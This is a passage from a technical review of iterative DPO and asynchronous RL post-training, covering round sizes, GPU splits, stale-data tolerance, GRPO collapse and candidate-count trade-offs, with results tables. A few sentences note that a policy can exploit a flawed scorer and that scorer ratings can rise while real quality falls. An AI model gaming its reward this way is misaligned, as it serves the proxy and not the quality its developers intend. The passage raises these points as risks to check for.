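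They first solve a toy case in which generation is free. The model's output is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The filter keeps a number *x* with probability e^(−*x*²/(2κ²)), so numbers near zero are most likely to pass, and a smaller κ makes the filter stricter. The next θ is the average of the numbers kept. On average, each round divides θ by *a* = 1 + σ²/κ², which brings it closer to the ideal value of zero. Each round also adds a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/*n_t*.

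Later rounds shrink the random errors from earlier ones, so a large error in round one hardly affects the result, while an error in the last round remains in full. The best division therefore gives later rounds more data:

$$n_t \propto a^t$$

If *a* is 2, three rounds should have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4. This puts 57% of the data in the last round and lowers the variance of the final error by 22% compared with equal rounds.

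For a more general class of models, Yang and colleagues prove that when every round has the same size *n*₀, the reward can have at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best possible by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*₀, no matter how many rounds there are. If the rounds grow in size, the reward can get as close to the best possible as desired.

They tested this on school mathematics problems, training Llama-3-8B on its own correct solutions. The harder versions add one or two clauses to each question. The table shows the largest constant and linear schedules they tried.

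| Correct solutions per round | Standard | One added clause | Two added clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| 25,600 every round | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Growing by 7,680 each round | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling each round | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

The doubling schedule performed best on all three sets, but by less than two points on two of them. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected it from several exponential schedules. In a second experiment, on removing noise from images, an exponential schedule was best at one noise level and a linear one was slightly better at the other.

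Neither experiment used preference pairs. A doubling schedule would put most of the budget into the last rounds. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the policy will by then have had the most training on its flawed scores. A developer who uses a doubling schedule should recheck the reward model before the largest round.

### Why rounds stop helping

Iterative DPO often stops improving after a few rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, ordinary DPO gave worse results in the third round than in the second. In *BideDPO* (2025), which trains image generators, quality rose for three rounds and dipped slightly in the fourth. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds on a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds, and the descriptions became more repetitive with each round.

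Three refreshes may still be too few. At *s* = 10, a run of 1,500 updates refreshes its candidates 150 times. In a large round, the policy trains for much longer on each set of candidates, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how far it has moved.

The plateau occurs partly because the policy learns only from answers it can already produce, a limit that the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) emphasizes. Training that makes good answers more likely can also make the candidates more alike. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the randomness of the policy's next-word choices fell sharply under every schedule with refreshes. The drop was smaller in their chat runs. *BideDPO* suggests that pairs become less informative when the better and worse answers differ only slightly.

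The scorer goes out of date too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which studies chat models in production, reports that reward models chose the preferred answer in only about 50% to 60% of pairs from later batches of data, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved after the team trained them on the new batch. Fresh candidates are little help if the scorer can't rank them, so the compute budget for many rounds should include updating the scorer.

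Repeated rounds can also strengthen unintended traits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked several traits over repeated DPO cycles on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two of them, labeled "lucky" and "bliss", grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, and in some runs reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

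Restarting from the initial model limits drift but repeats earlier training. Saving the policy after every round and keeping the one that does best on held-out prompts takes less compute, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* does this. The check should include a judge that didn't choose the training pairs, because the original scorer's ratings may keep rising after real quality has started to fall.

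## How should machines be divided when generation and training run side by side?

Each stage should get GPUs in proportion to the GPU time it needs, so that neither waits long for the other. Published splits range from seven training GPUs per generating GPU to four generating GPUs per training GPU. Running the stages side by side also means training on slightly stale candidates, which barely affects DPO but can make GRPO collapse.

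### What running side by side saves

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In a colocated synchronous pipeline, generation and training take turns on the same GPUs. A disaggregated synchronous pipeline gives each stage its own GPUs but still runs the stages in turn, so one group is always idle. In an asynchronous pipeline, one group generates the next batch while the other trains on an earlier one.

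The timeline below uses measurements from *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), in which Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with online DPO. They used one H100 to generate and seven to train. Each batch took 21 seconds to generate and 33 seconds to train on. Times are in seconds from the start and leave out communication delays.

| Batch | Synchronous: generating | Synchronous: training | Asynchronous: generating | Asynchronous: training | Asynchronous policy lag |
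|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–21 | 21–54 | 0–21 | 21–54 | 0 |
| 2 | 54–75 | 75–108 | 21–42 | 54–87 | 1 |
| 3 | 108–129 | 129–162 | 54–75 | 87–120 | 1 |

After the first batch, the asynchronous pipeline needs 33 seconds per update instead of 54. It is training-bound, meaning that training is the slower stage and the generating GPU waits for it. In a generation-bound pipeline, the training GPUs wait for candidates. If *g* and *t* are the times for generating and training, overlapping them makes each update faster by a factor of

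$$\frac{g+t}{\max(g,t)}$$

This is 1.64 here and can't exceed 2, which it reaches when both stages take equally long.

The real run gained less because generation slowed to 26 seconds and training to 39 when both ran at once. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the overhead of copying weights between GPUs and to a Python limit that lets only one thread run at a time.

The chatbot learned from synthetic preferences. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's comparisons of answers ranked new answers during DPO. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time after either synchronous or asynchronous training, up from 31.8% before DPO. The main results give the training times as 230 for synchronous and 142 for asynchronous, without a unit. The appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes for the same comparison, so asynchronous training reduced the time by either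 38% or 28%.

On GSM8K, where a program checks the answers, the two stages took almost the same time, 12.2 and 12.8 seconds. Asynchronous training cut the total time from 218 to 129 minutes, and the 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of the test problems, compared with 52.2% with synchronous training.

These savings are measured against the chatbot's synchronous timeline, in which GPUs are idle for 42% of their total time. If all eight GPUs took turns generating and training, and the work divided perfectly, an update would take 31.5 seconds, slightly less than the ideal asynchronous time. But generation doesn't divide that well. At the 4.8 milliseconds per token calculated earlier, one 1,024-token answer takes about 5 seconds, and extra GPUs don't shorten that unless several share the model. This raises the colocated time to about 34 seconds, not counting the time to switch between generation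 and training software.

### Choosing the split

*AREAL-DTA* (2026), which describes a faster way to train on answers with shared beginnings, gives a simple model of an asynchronous pipeline's speed:

$$\text{throughput} = \min\left(T_{\text{train}}\frac{N_{\text{train}}}{N},\; T_{\text{gen}}\frac{N_{\text{gen}}}{N}\right)$$

*N* is the total number of GPUs, with *N*_train assigned to training and *N*_gen to generation. *T*_train and *T*_gen are the speeds each stage would reach with all *N* GPUs. The slower stage limits the overall speed, so the best split makes both stages run at the same speed. Each stage's share of the GPUs then equals its share of the GPU time.

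The hypothetical DPO round from earlier needs 15.2 GPU-hours to generate and score five candidates per prompt, and 2.7 to train. If generation and training overlap fully on eight GPUs, the possible splits compare as follows.

| Generating and scoring / training GPUs | Hours generating and scoring | Hours training | Hours for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 / 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
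| 6 / 2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 / 1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The best split is six GPUs for generation and two for training. Training needs at least two because full training of an 8-billion-parameter model takes more memory than one H100 has. Even with this split, the two training GPUs are idle almost half the time. If all eight GPUs generated first and then trained, the round would take 2.2 hours. There is no reason to split the GPUs for a single offline round, since every candidate comes from the starting policy. Splitting becomes useful when the pipeline refreshes its candidates often.

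The split also depends on *n*. Under the same cost model, two candidates per prompt require about 2.3 generating GPUs per training GPU, and 20 require about 23.

Other published splits come from reinforcement learning. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with much longer reasoning, allowing about 14,000 tokens per answer. *MOLT* (2026) presents a training framework and tests its speed on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

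| Run | Generating GPUs | Training GPUs | Generating GPUs per training GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 8 billion parameters, online DPO | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| School mathematics, 1 billion, online DPO | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| AReaL, an asynchronous training system | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| AReaL with the faster training method | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 48 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Mixture-of-experts speed test, 30 billion | 8 | 8 | 1 |
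| Mathematics with long reasoning, 8 billion | 64 | 16 | 4 |

Only the two AReaL splits came out best in a reported sweep of different splits. During training, the faster method processes a shared beginning once instead of once per answer. This reduced the load on the training GPUs, so the next GPU was best used for generation. By the formula, the shift from 2/6 to 5/3 corresponds to training becoming about five times faster, but this is a rough estimate because there are only eight GPUs to divide.

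Training the chatbot took 11 times as much GPU time as generating two candidates per prompt, more than double the ratio that the cost model predicts. The training software probably ran far below the 40% of peak speed that the cost model assumes. Because a cost model can be this far off, a developer should time both stages for a few dozen updates before choosing the split.

### How much staleness DPO tolerates

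An asynchronous pipeline is useful only if training on older candidates works. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how many mini-batches the policy generated before training on them. With *N* mini-batches, the first update is on-policy and the last uses candidates that are *N* − 1 updates old. They tried *N* from 1 to 64, with 512 samples per mini-batch and 256 total updates.

The task was summarizing Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the measure of true quality, and a smaller reward model, trained on its preferences, was used to guide the policy. The policies were small, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

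The first experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The policy's win rate fell as *N* grew, but *N* = 2 was almost as good as *N* = 1. Every setting followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so staleness slowed the policy's progress along the curve but didn't change the win rate at a given KL divergence.

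Online DPO tolerated staleness best. PPO was better when fully on-policy, but it deteriorated quickly as staleness increased. So did RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. At *N* = 64, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

One possible explanation was that online DPO draws two answers per prompt. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the better of two answers. Its performance deteriorated too, which suggests that the contrast between a chosen and a rejected answer makes DPO robust. This is encouraging for pipelines that train on preference pairs, but less so for those that train only on the best candidates.

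Larger policies were also more robust to stale data. At *N* = 16 and 32, online DPO with a 410-million-parameter policy fell well short of its best result, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at *N* = 64. With a larger reward model, the policy reached the same win rate with less KL divergence but was no more tolerant of stale data.

On this evidence, a lag of one update is well within the safe range for an asynchronous pipeline. On the summarization task, that pipeline matched synchronous training at all three policy sizes and was 25% faster for the largest. Part of that speedup came from faster generation software rather than overlap, because the synchronous runs generated with slow training software. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that dedicated generation software was 12 times faster for a 7-billion-parameter model. The chatbot comparison is fairer because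 both pipelines generated with the fast software.

### Using GPUs that would otherwise wait

If moving a GPU from one stage to the other doesn't balance the pipeline, the faster stage can do extra work. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested one way to do this when generation is slower and one when training is slower.

A pipeline can become generation-bound when answers are long or when a judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. The training GPUs then have time to update the policy more than once on the same candidates. In models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, two or three updates per mini-batch raised the win rate for a given number of samples. But at any given win rate, the policy had also moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

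In the 2.8-billion-parameter summarization run, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used this time to sample four candidates per prompt instead of two, then trained on the best and worst. The average reward gap within a pair roughly doubled, close to the 1.8-fold increase expected for normally distributed scores.

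With half the learning rate and half as many updates, the policy reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with synchronous training, again at a higher KL divergence, although the difference shrank in larger models. Overlapping generation and training accounted for a factor of about 1.25. The other factor of 2 came from halving the updates, which the wider pairs made possible.

A higher KL divergence at an equal win rate is a drawback because the policy has changed more without winning more often, which gives it more opportunity to lose other abilities or exploit the scorer. A developer who fills idle time this way should check for both problems before counting the saved hours as a gain.

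### Generating many rollouts and training on a few

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to GRPO in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. Their previously mentioned method, PODS (policy optimization with down-sampling), trains on only the *m* of *n* rollouts whose rewards vary most. It runs generation and training in turn but addresses the same imbalance.

One study measured the imbalance between generation and training using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight A100s. Increasing the number of rollouts per GPU from 8 to 512 cut generation time per token 21-fold, but policy updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU. The usual solution is gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in several pieces and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. This saves memory but adds sequential steps.

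Xu and colleagues prove that, for some number *k*, the *k* highest-scoring rollouts and the *m* − *k* lowest-scoring ones form a subset with the maximum variance. This makes such a subset easy to find, even when *n* is too large to test every possible subset.

To prove this, suppose a subset includes a rollout that scores below the subset's average but leaves out one that scores even lower. Swapping in the lower one moves a score further from the average, so the variance can't fall. The same argument applies above the average. Repeating the swaps leaves only rollouts from the two ends of the ranking. A program can therefore sort the rewards once and compare the *m* + 1 possible values of *k*, which takes time proportional to *n* log *n*.

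In the rug example, the scores are 8.6, 7.4, 6.1, 3.8 and 1.9. For *m* = 3, the lemma leaves four subsets to compare:

| Highest scores kept, *k* | Scores in the subset | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1, 3.8, 1.9 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 8.6, 3.8, 1.9 | 7.95 |
| 2 | 8.6, 7.4, 1.9 | 8.51 |
| 3 | 8.6, 7.4, 6.1 | 1.04 |

PODS would train on the two blotting answers and the bleach answer. It would compute the GRPO weights from the average and standard deviation of these three scores alone, which worked better in tests than using those of the original group. With pass-or-fail rewards and an even *m*, the rule takes half its rollouts from the successes and half from the failures, if there are enough of each.

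Xu and colleagues compared PODS with GRPO in six settings, using models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and chemistry questions with checkable answers. PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO did.

The comparisons test two different changes. On eight GPUs, both methods generated 512 rollouts per prompt, but PODS saved training time by training on only 128. PODS was 1.7 times as fast in both of these runs. On a single GPU, PODS used spare generation capacity to generate two to eight times as many rollouts as GRPO. The 3.0-fold result overstates the effect of selection alone, because in that setting PODS also trained on 16 rollouts per prompt and GRPO on only 8.

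In one setting, Xu and colleagues varied the number of rollouts generated (*n*) and the number used in the update (*m*). The best *n* was about 64. Beyond 128, the longer generation time outweighed the benefit of having more rollouts to choose from. Results changed little with *m* until it fell to about 4. They recommend generating two to four times as many rollouts as the update uses. Keeping only the highest-scoring rollouts worked worse than keeping the set with the greatest variance in scores, because it left out examples of what the policy should avoid.

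When *m* = 2, this rule picks the same pair as best-against-worst DPO, which got worse results with large *n* in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Several differences could explain the conflict. The lowest reward on a mathematics problem usually means a wrong or badly formatted answer and is shared by many rollouts, whereas the lowest of 200 reward-model scores belongs to one unusual answer. PODS also normally trains on 8 or more rollouts per prompt, so each has less influence, and it samples new rollouts as the policy changes. No experiment has separated these explanations. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to GRPO on checkable tasks and say that open-ended dialogue may behave differently, so a preference pipeline should test the rule at *n* = 64 before adopting it.

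### When a few answers take much longer than the rest

Overlapping generation and training can alone at most halve the training time, but some asynchronous systems save more. In *MOLT*, 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model took 68.55 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 164.77 hours for synchronous training, a 2.4-fold difference. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost equal, at 48.80% and 48.91%. The extra saving comes from not waiting for the slowest answer in each batch.

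That wait can be long. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the Chinese company Meituan uses to train its reasoning models. The longest 1% of answers were more than ten times the median length. Generation takes 50–80% of the time in each step of such training. Discarding the longest answers would save time but bias training toward short ones.

Piché and colleagues explain why adding GPUs helps little. On one H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of answers generated at once, up to 128. Spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs leaves each with too few answers to work efficiently. Generating enough answers for many updates at once fills the GPUs again, but the answers are more out of date by the time they are used for training.

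Their system, PipelineRL, updates the generators in the middle of an answer. The generators pause briefly, load the new weights and continue from the same word. The beginning of a long answer may therefore come from a policy many updates older than the end. The greatest lag is approximately

$$\text{maximum lag} = \frac{\text{time to generate the longest answer}}{\text{time per update}}$$

The split of GPUs between generation and training affects how stale the data is as well as how fast the pipeline runs. If the longest answer takes four minutes to generate and each update takes 20 seconds, the answer's first words are 12 updates old by the time it is finished. Moving GPUs from generation to training increases this lag because updates become faster and the remaining generators have to handle more answers at once, which slows each answer down.

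On 128 H100s, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that generated data for 32 updates at a time. The conventional system became unstable at 64 updates. But Piché and colleagues didn't run the conventional system at full scale. They reproduced its learning with a modified version of PipelineRL and estimated its speed from smaller measurements, so the factor of two is partly a projection.

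Khatri and colleagues found a similar advantage in a much larger study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Updating the generators while they were still writing answers led to about the same final accuracy as alternating between generating large batches and training on them, but with less compute. Allowing a lag of up to four or eight updates worked equally well.

DORA avoids mixing policies within an answer. Its generators hold several versions of the policy at once, and the version that starts an answer also finishes it. As old versions finish their remaining answers, the system reassigns their GPUs to the newest one. On 128 GPUs, DORA trained on 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous system, but only 1.11 times as many as one that resumes unfinished answers under new weights. Resuming answers this way is simpler and provides most of the speedup. Learning was moderately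 slower with a maximum lag of three updates than with a maximum of one.

Answers in preference data are often a few hundred tokens long, so waiting for the longest one wastes less time than it would with the longer outputs of reasoning models. A pipeline that trains reasoning models on preferences would therefore gain more from running generation and training side by side.

### Keeping GRPO stable on stale data

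In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the safe amount of staleness depends on the learning rate. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, copying new weights to the generators every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

| Learning rate | Copy every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
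|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Runs were stable when the learning rate times the number of updates between copies to the generators was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Copying half as often therefore requires about half the learning rate. The product limits how far the policy can move before the generators catch up. A faster pipeline that needs a lower learning rate can lose part of its advantage, because each update usually achieves less.

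The runs that collapsed always did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. With copies every 32 updates, a test of 200 updates at the lowest learning rate in the table would have looked successful. A developer should use a few failed runs at higher learning rates to estimate when the chosen setting would collapse, then test it well past that point.

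The exact agreement in the table partly reflects how Song and colleagues measured collapse. They dated each collapse to a weight copy, so the earliest possible value with copies every 32 updates is 32. Most settings also had only one run. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested with copies every 16 updates, followed the same pattern but lasted twice as long before collapsing. All these runs used plain GRPO without correction for stale data.

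The usual correction multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. These weights can become extreme. If the current policy gives every token in a 500-token answer a probability just 1% higher, the weight is about 145. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track the problem with the effective sample size:

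$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here *w_i* is the weight of answer *i*. Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 3.2, because a single answer dominates the update. In their runs, the effective sample size collapsed shortly before the policy did.

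VCPO multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its on-policy value, so the policy takes smaller steps when a few answers dominate. It also changes the average it subtracts from the rewards, giving more influence to answers with large weights and large gradients. This second change makes each step 19% slower.

| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
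|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The last row gives the paper's headline speedup of 2.5. The VCPO run took 220 updates and the synchronous run took 300, so each update was 1.8 times as fast and the rest of the speedup came from needing fewer updates. VCPO remained stable with a lag of 128 updates, but the time savings levelled off at a lag of 10, so there is little reason to let candidates get older than that.

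## With a fixed sampling budget, is it better to draw more candidates per prompt or take more update steps?

On tasks with checkable answers, it is better to take more update steps when the sampling budget is small and to draw more candidates per prompt when it is large, up to a limit that depends on the model and the problems. Nearly all the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to DPO.

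### The budget and its three parts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this trade-off in the most detail, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They count the budget in rollouts:

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

*B_p* is the number of prompts per update, *n* the number of candidates per prompt, and *M* the number of updates. Counting tokens instead of rollouts led to nearly the same conclusions.

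The next table divides a hypothetical budget of one million rollouts, with 32 prompts in each update.

| *n* | Rollouts per update | Updates | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 3,906 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64 | 2,048 | 488 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 512 | 16,384 | 61 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,048 | 65,536 | 15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column follows their rule of raising the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts per update, starting from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024. At 8,192 rollouts per update, the model learned faster with this rule than with a constant rate, and it avoided the instability of raising the rate in direct proportion to the number of rollouts.

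Most of the runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model solved in 30–60% of 16 attempts. The hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16. On the easy set, the team added two terms to the loss, to keep the policy near the original model and its word choices varied. They removed both terms on the hard set, where they made training unstable. The runs on the two sets therefore differ in training recipe as well as problem difficulty.

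Cheng and colleagues tried 32 to 1,024 prompts per update and 8 to 2,048 candidates per prompt. Because of GPU limits, they capped each update at 65,536 rollouts on the easy set. On the hard set, they chose a cap of 16,384 to leave room for more updates within the same budget, so they could draw at most 512 candidates per prompt, even with only 32 prompts per update.

### How the frontier is built

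Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of prompts per update and, for each *n*, plotted accuracy on held-out problems against the number of rollouts used so far. One run gives a result for every budget up to its total, because the number of updates grows as the run continues.

From each run, they kept only the points where accuracy reached a new high, because a later checkpoint with equal or lower accuracy used more compute for no benefit. They fitted an S-shaped curve through the remaining points for each *n*. The highest curve at each budget gives the frontier, and its *n* is the best *n* for that budget. A second S-shaped curve describes how the logarithm of the best *n* changes with the logarithm of the budget.

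Each held-out set has only 300 problems, and keeping record highs favors lucky readings, so small differences between the curves mean little.

### The best *n* rises, then levels off

On the easy set, runs with a small *n* improved quickly and then stopped, while runs with a larger *n* started slowly and kept improving. The best *n* rose with the budget, up to about 512. Raising *n* to 2,048 brought no further gain.

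On the hard set, the best *n* also rose but levelled off earlier, and runs with 512 candidates ended with lower accuracy than runs with fewer. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many rollouts on problems the model never solves, which give no training signal. A smaller *n* leaves compute for more updates on problems the model sometimes solves.

The best *n* also depends on the size of the problem set. When the team cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best *n* levelled off at 256, and training with 512 overfitted. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger *n* again did better than 8 at high budgets, but on easy problems accuracy levelled off or fell at *n* = 128. Developers therefore shouldn't copy the 512, although the upward trend looks fairly general. It also appeared with two other reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and CISPO, and on AIME 2024,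 a competition outside the training data.

The number of prompts per update mattered much less than *n* on the easy set. These are the ranges over which accuracy moved as each setting changed:

| Setting changed | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Prompts per update | 1.9% | 2.2% |

Some developers first fix the total rollouts per update, such as at the largest batch their GPUs can generate efficiently. With that total fixed, more prompts and fewer candidates per prompt worked best on the easy set when there was time for only a few updates, and the reverse was true for long runs. The hard set showed no steady pattern. When all three settings are free, Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing *n* based on the budget, using the fewest prompts per update that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

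*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover over a narrower range, training 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 32 candidates per prompt. Using 32 candidates gave the lowest error for a given number of problems, but for a given amount of compute, fewer candidates did better at low budgets and more did better at high budgets.

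Taking more update steps doesn't require many more problems. Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training data fixed, repeating each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss in performance, though 100 repetitions caused overfitting.

### Sharpening and coverage

Average accuracy can rise because the policy solves familiar problems more reliably, which Cheng and colleagues call sharpening, or because it solves more problems at least occasionally, which they call coverage. Using four attempts per problem, they measure sharpening by the share of problems with all four answers correct (worst@4) and coverage by the share with at least one correct (best@4).

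Suppose one policy always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second policy solves every problem half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but the first scores 50% on both best@4 and worst@4, while the second scores 94% on best@4 and 6% on worst@4.

On the easy set, sharpening needed a larger *n* than coverage. Even a small group usually contains a correct answer to an easy problem, so extra candidates mainly make the policy more consistent. Coverage needed the larger *n* on the hard set, because correct answers are rare and a small group usually misses them. Coverage and sharpening conflicted most clearly on problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, where a larger *n* kept improving best@4 but worst@4 was highest at *n* = 64.

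The best *n* therefore depends on how the developer will use the model. A large *n* increases coverage, which helps on hard problems if a service samples several answers and checks them. A service that returns a single answer needs a more moderate *n*.

### Why more updates don't always win

A simple theory predicts that more updates should always be better. It treats a single prompt as a bandit, a learning problem with a fixed set of actions, each with its own chance of reward. Here the actions are the possible answers, and training can adjust the probability of each one separately. After *t* updates with *n* samples each, the policy's expected shortfall from the best possible reward is at most about

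$$\frac{a}{nt} + \frac{b}{t}$$

where *a* reflects sampling noise and *b* is a much smaller constant. A fixed budget fixes *nt*, and with it the first term. The second term shrinks as the number of updates grows, so the theory favors the smallest possible *n*.

However, the preference for smaller groups is weak when *n* is small. If *a* is 100, *b* is 1 and the budget is 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.0101 at *n* = 1, 0.011 at *n* = 10 and 0.02 at *n* = 100. Larger groups raise the bound substantially only when *n* approaches *a*/*b*, which is 100 in this example.

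The theory can explain why a larger *n* might do little harm, but not why it helps. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to interference between problems. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps with one problem can make it worse at another.

One test for interference compared *n* = 8 and *n* = 128 candidates per prompt after the same number of rollouts. With eight candidates, many easy problems ended with success rates near 100%, but some ended near zero, even though the model had solved every easy problem at least 30% of the time before training. Progress was more even with 128 candidates. On the hard set, 128 candidates left fewer problems unsolved, while eight produced larger gains on a smaller subset of problems.

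Interference between problems would cause uneven progress, but so could the noisier updates from small groups. Runs with different mixtures of problems give stronger evidence that problems affect each other. Training only on problems the model had never solved made it much worse at easier ones, and replacing half of the unsolved problems with easy ones largely prevented this.

### Compute curves and very large groups

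Because a large *n* starts slowly, a short trial can point to the wrong setting for a long run. Khatri and colleagues address this by fitting a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolating it. In ScaleRL, the training recipe that came out of their study, the held-out success rate *R* after using compute *C* follows

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{half}}/C)^{k}}$$

*R*₀ is the success rate before training, *R*_max is the ceiling, *C*_half is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *k* is 2, close to the value reported for ScaleRL, the run makes 20% of its possible gain by half of *C*_half, 80% by twice *C*_half and 94% by four times *C*_half. For the longest reported run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

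Khatri and colleagues also tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 candidates per prompt, reducing the number of prompts to keep the total batch the same. The fitted curves hardly changed. This conflicts less with *IsoCompute Playbook* than it seems to, because *n* varied only fourfold and every increase meant using fewer prompts. Khatri and colleagues suggest that differences may appear with larger batches.

Enlarging the whole batch raised the performance ceiling, though runs with large batches looked worse early on. But batch size probably doesn't explain the benefit Cheng and colleagues found from a larger *n* on their easy set. Increasing *n* also enlarges the batch unless the number of prompts falls, but adding prompts enlarged it too and changed accuracy far less.

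*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares a much wider range of candidate counts. The experiments started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 candidates per prompt. One run continued with 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts per update, and another used 512 candidates for each of 128 prompts.

| Run | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
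|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | n/a | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| *n* = 16, 225 more updates | 4.4 million | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| *n* = 16, 535 more updates | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| *n* = 512, 107 more updates | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| *n* = 512, 191 more updates | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With a similar number of rollouts, the run with 512 candidates scored higher on all three after a fifth as many updates. But the average advantage was only 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test results at equal training time. This difference was statistically significant, though the significance test measures variation between problems, not between repeated training runs.

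Some of the advantage came from efficiency. Generating 512 answers to the same prompt kept the GPUs busier and made better use of the prompt cache, which raised the speed from 36.5 to 72.4 answers per second. Both runs also discarded groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong. This filter kept 62% of the rollouts with 512 candidates and 41% with 16, so the run with 512 trained on about 60% more rollouts from a similar number generated.

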